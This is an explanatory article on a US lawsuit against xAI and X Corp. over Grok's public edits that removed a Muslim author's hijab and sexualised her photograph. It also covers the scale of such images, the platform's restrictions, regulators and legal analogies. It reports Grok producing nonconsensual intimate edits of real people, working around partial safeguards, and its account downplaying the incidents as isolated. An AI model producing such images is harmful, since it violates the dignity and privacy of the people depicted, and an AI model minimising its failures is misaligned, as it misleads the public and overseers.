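# Al-Khatahtbeh v. X.AI Corp., the lawsuit over Grok's removal of a Muslim author's hijab

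## The photograph, the altered images and the lawsuit

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, an American author and the founder of the media platform Muslim Girl, filed *Al-Khatahtbeh v. X.AI Corp.* in a US federal court in California on 18 November 2026. She is suing xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. Grok can edit photographs, and X users can publicly send requests to its account on the network. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that in January 2026 strangers asked Grok to alter a photograph of her and that Grok posted the results. According to her complaint, some of the images showed her without her hijab, a headscarf that many Muslim women wear as a religious practice, and some showed her in sexualised form. No court has yet tested these allegations.

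Al-Khatahtbeh grew up in New Jersey in a family of Jordanian and Palestinian descent. She started MuslimGirl.com in 2009, when she was 17 and in high school. The Christian Science Monitor's *How one 'Jersey girl' created a space for Muslim millennials* describes the blog as an answer to anti-Muslim bullying. It has since grown into what Muslim Girl calls the biggest media platform for Muslim women's voices in the United States, with journalism, video, brand consulting and an annual Muslim Women's Day. She published a book, *Muslim Girl: A Coming of Age*, in 2016, and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in 2020. She has said publicly that she took up the hijab as a teenager, partly as an act of resistance to Islamophobia, so anyone who wanted to hurt her could easily have learned what it meant to her.

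### From the post to the police report

The photograph dates from 1 January 2026, the day Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor of New York. Al-Khatahtbeh posted a selfie from the inauguration, according to *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Estadão. She was wearing a fur coat and a hijab, so anything intimate in the later versions came from the editing.

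The fullest public account of what followed is Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which is based on the 47-page complaint and quotes it. Several accounts commented under her post, asking Grok for sexually explicit images of her. She alleges that Grok "would respond to these requests by posting the requested images," so they appeared on X under Grok's name. Users did the same with a great many other posts that winter. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

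Al-Khatahtbeh says she learned of the images around 2 January and reported them to Grok and X at about the same time. She alleges that the companies did not remove the images immediately, and that the posts were "just hidden from Plaintiff's view while remaining viewable to all other users." A person in her position could therefore think the images had been removed.

The posts may have been hidden from Al-Khatahtbeh for an innocent reason. Social networks commonly hide a reported post from the person who reported it, so that they don't have to see it while moderators decide what to do. If that happened here, her grievance would lie mostly in the delay that followed, and in whether anyone told her that the posts were still up. X's records should show who could see each post and when. Al-Khatahtbeh would normally get such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side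 has to hand over relevant material, but the case is still far from that stage.

She went to the police on or around 3 January. She says they advised her on or around 12 January to make her X account private, which would limit her posts to followers she had approved. This might have kept strangers from sending Grok new prompts under her photographs, but it would have done little about the existing images, because those were on Grok's account. The advice is also awkward for someone whose work is addressing the public.

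By 20 March, eleven weeks after her first reports, X or xAI had concealed or removed more of the images, but according to the complaint others were still publicly available on X. Bot Mutiny gives her account of what was online only up to that date. It is unclear how many of the images, if any, were still up when she filed suit eight months later.

### Three kinds of image

Al-Khatahtbeh describes several kinds of images, which the law is likely to treat differently. In some, Grok put her in bikinis or lingerie. In at least one, it removed her hijab and her outfit. Others showed a racial slur and a derogatory word written on her forehead.

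The usual legal term for the sexualised pictures is "nonconsensual intimate image", which means a real or fabricated intimate picture of a person that is made or shared without their consent. Laws differ on what counts as intimate, and the California statute behind her first claim uses the narrower phrase "sexually explicit". She relies on that statute because it covers material that someone has created or substantially altered digitally, so the first claim rests on what Grok did to her body and clothing. Estadão put the hijab in its headline and called this the first suit against xAI over the removal of one. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who knows only the headline would expect a case about religious insult, not one whose first claim is about sexual imagery.

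Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers have tried to close that gap. They argue in the complaint that the removal of the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and that it "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity." On this view, removing the headscarf was part of how the pictures sexualised her, so a court should not treat it as a separate and lesser edit. The argument is easier to make about the picture that removed both the hijab and the clothes than about one that uncovers her hair and leaves her otherwise dressed. Estadão reports that users asked for the hijab's removal in several cases, but it is unclear from the public accounts how many of the results changed only that. The number could matter a good deal, because those pictures are the most likely to fall outside the first claim.

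A slur on someone's forehead is not sexual, so it probably adds little to a claim about sexually explicit material. It is good evidence of hostility, and it makes the episode hard to dismiss as a crude joke about clothes. But it most directly proves the hostility of whoever wrote the prompt. Al-Khatahtbeh is suing the companies, not those users, so for any claim that requires proof of intent she will have to show the companies' own state of mind, such as what they knew about Grok's output and what they chose to do about it.

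### The filing

The case, number 5:26-cv-14072, is in the San José division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are X Corp. and three companies in the xAI group (X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X.AI Holdings LLC). Elon Musk folded xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026, about nine months before Al-Khatahtbeh sued, but SpaceX is not a defendant. Some people now call the business SpaceXAI.

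Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyer is Hillary Nappi, who leads AWK Survivor Advocate Attorneys, a practice for survivors of sexual assault and abuse. Nappi's background is in sexual exploitation, not religious discrimination or technology contracts, which suggests how Al-Khatahtbeh's side sees the case. Nappi has also dealt with this defendant before. According to the profile *Hillary M. Nappi*, from her practice's legal network, AWKO, she worked on a brief that the advocacy groups CHILD USA and RAINN submitted in *Doe v. Twitter*. The brief concerned Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content that others provide, which is an obvious defence for a social network in this case. CHILD USA has since made Nappi chair of its board, as Westfair Communications' *Protecting Children and Bringing Justice to Survivors* (2026) reported the day before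 Al-Khatahtbeh filed.

The complaint contains seven causes of action, which are the separate legal grounds on which a plaintiff asks to win. In plain terms, Al-Khatahtbeh claims the following:

1. Intentional distribution of nonconsensual sexual images: the companies deliberately spread sexually explicit pictures of her without her consent, contrary to section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code.
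2. Strict liability for design defect: Grok was dangerous because of how the companies planned it, and they must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful.
3. Strict liability for marketing defect and failure to warn: the companies put Grok before the public without adequate warning of what it could do to people.
4. Negligence in design, development and operation: the companies built and ran Grok with less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
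5. Negligent undertaking: the companies took on a task that was meant to protect others and then carried it out carelessly.
6. Negligence, with damages for emotional distress: the companies' carelessness caused her serious distress, and she can recover money for that distress.
7. Intentional infliction of emotional distress: the companies behaved outrageously, and either meant to cause her severe distress or recklessly ignored the likelihood of it.

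The claims overlap a lot, which is normal, because plaintiffs' lawyers plead several routes to the same result so that losing one does not end the case. But the claims require different proof. The first and seventh depend on what the companies intended or knowingly risked. The second and third treat Grok as a product, as a court might treat a power tool, and depend on whether it was fit to be released. The rest are about carelessness. X's handling of her reports seems to fit the fifth, since a company that invites people to report abuse has arguably taken on a duty to handle those reports properly.

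None of the seven claims is for religious discrimination. The hijab matters as a fact about what happened to Al-Khatahtbeh and how badly it hurt her. It may matter more to the six later claims than to the first, because none of those six requires a picture to be sexually explicit. If a judge decided that the California statute didn't cover an image of her uncovered hair, she could still argue that a defective or carelessly run product had produced it and caused her distress. But she would lose the claim that fits her story most directly, along with the fixed sums per violation that the statute allows. She wants money and an injunction, a court order that would make the companies delete the images and change how Grok handles such requests.

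Unlike many people in her position, Al-Khatahtbeh is suing alone and under her own name. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them and are fighting in the same federal courthouse to stay anonymous. Others sued much sooner than she did. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reported a class action that reached the same federal district on 23 January, three weeks after she first saw the pictures of herself.

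Al-Khatahtbeh also alleges she never created an account with Grok or any other xAI product and never agreed to xAI's terms of service. This may matter because companies often use such terms to fix where a dispute must be heard, and in the case KQED describes, xAI is trying to move the suit to Texas. However, she did have an account on X, which has its own terms.

### CAIR's welcome and the companies' silence

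Long before the lawsuit, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), which describes itself as the largest Muslim civil rights and advocacy organisation in the United States, demanded that Musk stop Grok from making sexually explicit images of women and children. CAIR issued the statement after X had limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying customers. It condemned the alleged use of Grok to "unveil" Muslim women and noted reports that the separate Grok app and website could still remove clothing from pictures of real people. CAIR also asserted that Grok's creators had "clearly" trained it on sources hostile to Islam. CAIR gave no evidence for this in the statement, and the claim does not appear in the published accounts of Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint. According to those accounts, Al-Khatahtbeh instead alleges that xAI failed to filter sexual content out of Grok's training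 data.

The day after Al-Khatahtbeh filed, CAIR and its New Jersey chapter welcomed the suit. As paraphrased in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they called the removal of hijabs and other clothing from women's pictures a profound invasion of personal dignity, bodily autonomy and religious freedom, and said that technology companies cannot hide behind innovation while people use their platforms for abuse. They also described the suit as an attempt to hold xAI accountable for enabling harassment by anti-Muslim bigots and sexists. CAIR is not a party to the case, so its wording does not bind anyone. Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers go further than CAIR and allege that the companies generated and posted the images themselves. Proving this would be more useful than proving that they enabled harassment, because a defendant may say it merely hosted what its users did.

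xAI had made no official comment on the suit by 19 November, according to Estadão. Bot Mutiny, writing a day later from the complaint alone, could not say whether either company had responded in court. By early December no press report had mentioned a reply or a ruling. It would be a mistake to read much into this. Under the federal rules a defendant normally has 21 days to respond once the plaintiff has formally delivered the complaint, and about 60 if it agrees to do without formal delivery. Even if Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers delivered the papers on the day they filed, the companies would have until 9 December 2026.

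## How Grok edited strangers' photographs, and on what scale

The strangers who targeted Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie only had to tag Grok's account in a reply and describe the edit they wanted. They didn't need her permission or any skill at editing pictures.

### From a reply to a public picture

Grok processed such replies automatically. It took in the photograph and the user's written request (the prompt), and an image model generated a new picture based on the photograph. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies this model as xAI's Aurora. Grok's account then posted the result in the same thread, where the person in the photograph and everyone else could see it.

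A photograph of a woman in a hijab doesn't show her hair, so Aurora had to generate hair that looked plausible, and it generated bodies in the same way. This makes "removing" a slightly misleading word for what it did. The face still looked like the real person's, so other people could recognise her.

xAI could have stopped a picture at several points, by refusing the prompt, checking the finished image or holding back the post. Software had to do this checking, because at the height of the episode Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour. Some checks did exist. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes.

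The best description of how people used the Grok account comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. The report draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post, so people mostly used Grok under other people's posts. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. The 97.5% figure doesn't give the share of edits that lacked consent, because it includes replies that only asked Grok a question, and the person who posted a photograph is not always the person pictured in it.

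Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images that Grok produced over the same eight days at the request of about 8,500 users. Only 6% showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Al-Khatahtbeh is better known than most of them, but she was posting on X in the same way.

Standalone "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, existed long before this. Their users typically upload a photograph and get the altered version back privately. They may well share it, but they have to decide to do that separately and find an audience. Grok's account made the picture and published it in one step, directly under the victim's post. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) describes one such picture, of three Muslim women whose headscarves Grok had removed. It drew more than 700,000 views, an audience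 few users of a private app could reach.

### From spicy mode to the December feature

xAI had offered image generation since 2024, and by May 2025 X users were getting Grok to put women from ordinary photographs into bikinis or lingerie. That summer the company launched Grok Imagine, an app for making images and short videos. It had a "spicy mode" for sexual material.

On 15 August 2025, a coalition of fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked enforcement authorities to investigate Grok Imagine. The federation wrote again on 5 January 2026. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) said that the image tool had been part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, but that a Grok account would now produce images from them on command in a public feed. Winters called this the result of "foreseeable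 and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

The August letter looks useful to Al-Khatahtbeh because some of her claims depend on what the companies knew. But the coalition addressed it to regulators, so her lawyers would still have to show that xAI knew about it. The coalition was also complaining about an app, four months before strangers used Grok's account on X to alter her picture. The reports from May 2025 are closer to what happened to her.

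According to an Agence France-Presse report carried by LexisNexis, xAI added a feature to X in December 2025 that let users edit pictures of real people with a short text request. Requests to undress women rose in the last days of the month. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that post. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many.

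Musk's post probably amplified the trend more than it started it, since the requests were already growing. The post shows that the head of xAI knew by New Year's Eve that Grok could put a real person in a bikini. But Musk was joking about a picture of himself, so it doesn't show he knew that strangers were doing this to women without their consent. Al-Khatahtbeh posted her selfie the next day.

### How many images

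The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million sexualised images, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In the same sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

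If the sample was random, it is large enough to make the 65% figure very precise. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and age is hard to judge from a generated image, which adds more uncertainty.

CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the researchers did not look at the prompts. The total therefore includes pictures that Grok made from text alone, with no real person in them, and pictures that people requested of themselves. It is a good estimate of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but not of how many people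 were victims.

Conger and colleagues got their lower figure, at least 1.8 million, by counting only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud, using a third method, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images from the week before. The three results are closer than the headlines suggest. Roughly half of the images Grok posted showed people wearing very little, though the exact share depends on who and what the researchers counted.

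Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The article gives a figure of 79 an hour for the other top five websites, but does not make clear whether this is an average for each site or for all five combined. WIRED later reported, also from Oh's data, that X was producing 20 times as much as the top five combined, at a time when Grok was making more than 1,500 images an hour. That is about 75 an hour for the five sites together, so the 79 is probably a combined figure too.

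Converted to a common rate, the estimates look like this:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 11,400 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | About 88 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 8,300 |
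| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 |
| Oh | 7 January | Sexualised images | More than 7,700 |
| Oh | Around 9 January | "Harmful" images, including undressing and added nudity | More than 1,500 |

Most of the gap between CCDH and Oh probably comes from what they counted. Grok posted an average of about 20,000 images an hour in those nine days, so Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour would be about a third of its output, compared with CCDH's 65%. CCDH's definition includes pictures of people in ordinary swimwear, which Oh may not have considered suggestive. Oh also measured single days, while CCDH averaged over eleven, the first two before the surge. If anything, that should have made CCDH's rate lower than Oh's, not higher.

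Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a much smaller count from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour, on 31 December. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because Copyleaks called it conservative and counted only images in the stream it observed. It is also the only one of these counts restricted to images that seemed to lack consent, which matter most to someone in Al-Khatahtbeh's position. Nobody has published a reliable total for those images.

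### What X changed in January

X first restricted the feature on 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Oh's count, which covers only what Grok posted publicly, fell from more than 7,700 sexualised images an hour to more than 1,500, which suggests that the restriction removed about four-fifths of them. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) noted that people who did not pay could still alter photographs, and WIRED found that the private chatbot on X and the standalone Grok app still produced bikini images and much more graphic material. Some users may have moved there. Even so, the change helped the women in the photographs somewhat, because a picture that stays on one person's phone does less damage than one posted under their name.

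On 14 January X went further and said it had taken technical measures to prevent the "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" by Grok's account, as quoted in *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The restriction applied to paying subscribers too. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked such edits worldwide but blocked wholly generated pictures of the same kind only where they are illegal.

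Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. The new rule did not cover Grok's app or website. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images of people after users told it the subjects did not consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated that finding in October without dating the tests, so it is weak evidence of Grok's behaviour by then.

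X's block also applied only to revealing clothing, and a picture of a woman with her hair uncovered is not revealing in the usual sense. WIRED had already found that about 5% of a sample of Grok's images involved religious or cultural dress. Grok still removed a hijab from a picture when the Guardian tried it in October.

The restrictions came after Grok had edited Al-Khatahtbeh's photograph, but they may still matter to her lawsuit. Her lawyers could point to them as a sign that xAI could have limited the feature earlier, although American courts restrict the use of later repairs to prove that a product was defective. The gaps in the restrictions also support her request for an injunction, since a judge would be less likely to order a fix if xAI had already fixed the problem.

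The restrictions did not affect pictures that were already online. According to Engadget, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. If that happened with adults' pictures too, it could help explain why Al-Khatahtbeh was still finding images in March, although she also alleges that X hid some posts from her instead of removing them.

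### What Musk and the companies said

In its first formal response, on 3 January, X said it removed illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police. It added that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X did not mention any responsibility on the part of the company whose software made the images.

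Grok's own account instead described the images as isolated cases caused by a safeguard failure that had since been fixed, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. The hourly counts make "isolated" hard to defend. But a chatbot will produce an apology or an excuse if a user asks for one, so the statement is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI believed.

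When WIRED asked xAI about the images of Muslim women, it received an automated reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". Meanwhile, Musk was praising Grok and joking about the trend. In mid-January he wrote, "I am not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." His statement covers only naked children, while CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images included children in swimwear or underwear, so both could be true. The statement also doesn't cover adults, who were almost all of the people pictured.

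By August xAI had sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports the enforcement figures in the company's filing. xAI said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. It said those reports led to close to 250 arrests in 2026. The figures suggest a serious effort against images of children, but they give little idea of what xAI does when the person in the picture is an adult.

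### Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain

Governments outside the United States moved much faster than the courts. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. Its communications ministry said it wanted to protect women, children and the wider community from fake pornographic content. Malaysia followed a day later, citing "repeated failures by X Corp". Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

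Britain moved more slowly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, and the next day the government's technology minister publicly demanded that X act (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content. It asked whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, and whether it took illegal images down quickly. When X announced its block, Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

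The British investigation was limited because the Act mainly covers services where users can share content with one another. That includes Grok's account on X, but generally not a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom said in a February 2026 update that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A separate change in the law partly closed this gap. From 6 February, it was a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, not only to share one.

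In February Ofcom also announced its own audit of Grok on X, using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In September 2026 it warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Ofcom is still investigating the company that provides X in Britain. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case now covers only X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography for now, without making a finding, after X changed its age checks. It has not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out why it thinks X broke the law and give X a chance to respond before any final decision. The maximum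 fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom expects to publish another update before the end of the year.

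## What is harmed when a hijab is removed from a photograph

X's January block and most of the official responses dealt with sexual images. But an edit that leaves a woman fully dressed can still show her in a way she would never have agreed to. Leaving aside the bikinis and lingerie, the wrong Al-Khatahtbeh alleges is that someone made and published a realistic picture of an identifiable woman without a covering she chooses to wear.

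Women who wear the hijab usually cover their hair in front of men outside their close family and uncover it at home or among other women. This lets a woman control who sees her hair. The hair isn't a secret, and she need not think of it as sexual. Muslims disagree about whether their religion requires the hijab, and women give many different reasons for wearing it. Al-Khatahtbeh's reasons were partly political, so for her the edit erased a public statement as well as a religious practice.

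### Nudity, false light, insult and discrimination

Nudity is the closest comparison. Almost everyone regards their genitals as private, so a court doesn't have to ask whether a particular plaintiff does. Most women don't regard their hair as private, and an outsider can only tell whether a particular woman does from how she lives. An edit that removes only a headscarf may therefore fall outside laws on sexual images, including the California statute in Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim.

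The picture is also false. American law has a claim called false light, for publicity that gives a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone. Al-Khatahtbeh has not brought this claim, and it wouldn't fit her case very well because it depends on viewers being misled. Anyone who saw these pictures in the original thread could also see the requests for them and Grok's name on the results. Someone who found a copy elsewhere might believe that she had given up the hijab. A label reading "made with AI" would correct that belief, but Al-Khatahtbeh would still be looking at a picture of herself unveiled.

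The slur on her forehead would have been an insult in plain text too. But removing a hijab from a photograph doesn't require contempt, because photo software can do it by accident.

Religious discrimination means treating someone worse because of their religion, and the laws against it mainly bind governments, employers, landlords and businesses. In January Grok was putting women of all kinds into bikinis, so it is hard to argue that the software singled out Muslims, though some of its users clearly did. The argument is stronger against a company that blocks the removal of other clothes but still allows the removal of a hijab. Grok roughly fit that description by October 2026, but that was about nine months after the edits in this case.

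### Tearing off a scarf in person

Al-Khatahtbeh has compared the edit to someone tearing the scarf off her head in person, which has been prosecuted as a federal crime in the United States. In 2016 Gill Parker Payne pleaded guilty to using force to obstruct a Muslim woman's free exercise of religion by pulling off her hijab on a Southwest Airlines flight.

The comparison seems right about what the woman loses. In both cases, a stranger overrides a decision that was hers to make, usually because of what the scarf means, and does it in front of other people.

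The comparison with Payne's act fails because force made his act a federal crime, and nobody touched Al-Khatahtbeh. Nobody saw her hair either, because Grok generated the hair in the pictures. If a woman believes she must cover herself in front of unrelated men, a computer-generated image of her without a scarf doesn't mean she has broken that duty.

However, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish a fabricated nude without consent, even though the image doesn't show the victim's real body. If fabrication is no excuse there, it is hard to see why it should be a complete excuse for an image that removes a hijab. A defendant could more plausibly argue that hair is less private than a naked body, but that argument is about how serious the harm is.

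In some ways the picture is worse than the physical act. A woman can put her scarf back on, and only the people in the cabin see her without it. The picture of three unveiled women reached far more people, drawing more than 700,000 views, and copies can outlast the post. Still, a view on X may be a half-second glance at an obvious fake, so the view count isn't directly comparable to the number of witnesses in the cabin.

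### Julien Odoul and the woman in the pink dress

The French politician Julien Odoul, of the far-right National Rally, has tried to unveil one woman in person and another in a picture. In October 2019, at a session of the regional council of Bourgogne-Franche-Comté, he demanded that a Muslim mother accompanying her son's school trip take off her headscarf or leave. The boy cried and his mother had to comfort him, according to the Associated Press report that SmarterArticles cites. The scene was humiliating, but the mother could refuse. The council's president, Marie-Guite Dufay, also took her side and told Odoul that neither French law nor the chamber's rules banned the headscarf.

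By September 2026 Odoul was a member of the National Assembly and his party's spokesman there. On 4 September Aly Diouara, a left-wing deputy, shared a picture on X of a young woman crossing the road in a hijab and a long pink dress, with the caption "Liberté". Odoul replied the next day with a version in which her hair was uncovered and she wore a sleeveless top and trousers, captioned "Liberté française!" The woman had no part in the men's argument. The broadcaster franceinfo described her as an unknown woman who had become famous online despite herself.

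Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Guardian reporters could not tell which software Odoul had used, or whether he had altered the picture himself. According to SmarterArticles, he said AI had made it. No public account connects the picture to Grok.

Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy, reported the matter to the Paris prosecutor. Idir (2026), in *Un député RN utilise l’IA pour « retirer » le voile d’une femme*, calls her filing a *signalement*, a report of facts that may amount to a crime. The prosecutor decides whether to pursue it. Sebaihi cited provocation to discrimination, under France's press law of 1881, and the use of an algorithm to transform a real person's image without permission.

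Odoul's statement that AI made the picture could weaken the ground about algorithms. That ground is probably based on article 226-8 of the French Penal Code, which makes it an offence to publish an AI-generated picture of someone without their consent, unless it is obvious that AI made it or the publisher says so. The offence is therefore mostly about deception. A neighbouring article on sexual deepfakes has no exception for labelled pictures. If someone publishes a labelled picture that removes a Frenchwoman's hijab, she may have to rely on the law against provocation to discrimination, which protects religious groups from hostility and has little to do with her control over her own image.

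Odoul's picture wasn't sexual in any ordinary sense, so if it wronged the woman in the pink dress, unveiling can be a wrong by itself. That supports Al-Khatahtbeh's account of her distress. It is less helpful to her lawyers' argument that removing her hijab was part of the sexualisation, because it shows that a woman can be unveiled without being sexualised. They will have to prove the connection from her own pictures and the prompts used to make them.

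### About 25 pictures out of 500

Odoul's edit drew attention because he is a politician. The best evidence that ordinary users made similar edits comes from WIRED, which reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between 6 and 9 January. In about 5% of them, a user had got Grok to take religious or cultural clothing off a woman or put it on her.

Five per cent of 500 is about 25 pictures. They involved hijabs, burqas, saris, Japanese school uniforms and early twentieth-century bathing suits. An unknown number of the 25 involved removing a hijab, so the 5% figure is not the share of Grok's images that unveiled Muslim women.

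If the sample was random, the true share of images involving such clothing was probably between 3% and 7%. Five per cent of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the eleven days the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied would be about 230,000. Nobody has published a count of how many removed a hijab, but if a tenth did, to take an illustrative figure, there would have been about 23,000 such pictures, which suggests that Al-Khatahtbeh's experience was far from unique.

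WIRED was probably right to count edits that add religious clothing as well as edits that remove it. A user who has Grok put a burqa on a woman who doesn't wear one exposes nothing, but still overrides her choice about religious dress. This does the same harm as removing a hijab if the harm lies in taking over how a woman presents her faith, but not if it lies in exposure. Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint refers to "her religious presentation and identity", which suggests the first, broader view.

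### Australia's definition of an intimate image

Australian law takes the narrower view, that the wrong is exposure. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, who is the country's online safety regulator, can order a service to remove an intimate image that someone has posted without the subject's consent. Section 15 of the Act defines "intimate image". It covers pictures of private parts and of private activities such as undressing, as one would expect, but also a picture of a person without religious or cultural attire, on three conditions:

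1. Because of their religious or cultural background, the person consistently wears that attire whenever they are in public.
2. The picture shows, or appears to show, the person without it.
3. The picture shows them in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would "reasonably expect to be afforded privacy".

Under the section, it also doesn't matter whether anyone has altered the picture, so a fabricated one can qualify. The definition isn't limited to women or to Islam.

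The privacy condition is much easier to apply to a real photograph than to an edit like Grok's. If a man posts a snapshot of his former wife at home without her headscarf, the picture was clearly taken somewhere private. But Al-Khatahtbeh took her selfie at a mayor's inauguration, among other people, where nobody would expect privacy. If "circumstances" means the setting that the picture shows, the edit does not meet the condition.

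The word could also refer to the state in which the picture shows her. If a woman always covers her hair in public, a picture of her uncovered appears to show a private moment, whatever the background. This second reading seems better because the Act applies the same privacy condition to pictures of private parts, and it would be strange if someone could escape the law by setting a fabricated nude in a public square. But the text is ambiguous, and a regulator who relied on this part of the definition against an AI edit should expect a dispute.

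The Australian Act gives Al-Khatahtbeh no rights in a Californian court, but it is useful to her as an example of how legislators can protect religious dress in a law on intimate images without calling hair sexual. Its test is based on what the person habitually wears.

### The New York police photographs

The nearest American comparison is a 2018 lawsuit over real photographs. Jamilla Clark and Arwa Aziz sued New York City because police had made them take off their hijabs for arrest photographs in 2017. Clark later said she had felt naked. In 2020 the police changed their policy to generally allow religious head coverings in arrest photographs, as long as the person's face was visible.

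The city agreed in 2024 to pay $17.5 million to settle the case. It covered people whom police had required to remove religious head coverings for photographs between March 2014 and August 2021. More than 3,600 people were eligible, and each was to receive between $7,824 and $13,125.

The pictures were ordinary head-and-shoulders photographs of women with their hair showing. Most people would see nothing intimate in them, but the city paid thousands of dollars a person. The sum doesn't reflect harm alone, because cities also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Still, after this case, a defendant would struggle to argue that no reasonable person could be seriously distressed by such a picture.

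Judge Ronald Gould of the federal appeals court that covers California described the harm in similar terms in *Khatib v. County of Orange* (2011), a case in which officers at a courthouse jail had made a woman remove her headscarf. He wrote in a separate opinion that a Muslim woman who has to appear uncovered before strange men may feel shame and distress.

Both cases differ from Al-Khatahtbeh's because the women were physically uncovered in front of men who had power over them, and because they were suing governments under laws that protect religious practice from the state. Those laws don't bind xAI and X Corp., which are private companies, and a New York settlement isn't a precedent. Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers can use this history as evidence that the distress is real and that a company could have foreseen it, which matters for her negligence claims, but they can't use it to show that the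 companies broke the law.

### Headshots, turbans and compulsory veiling

A woman who removes the hijab from her own photograph wrongs nobody. She may want to see how a haircut would look, or she may have stopped wearing a scarf and want her old pictures to match. Al-Khatahtbeh's proposed injunction could stop her. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the order would require the companies to refuse prompts to remove clothing from "an identifiable real person", apparently with no exception for the user's own picture. That breadth may be justified, since Grok can't easily tell whose face is in a photograph, but it would also block edits that wrong nobody.

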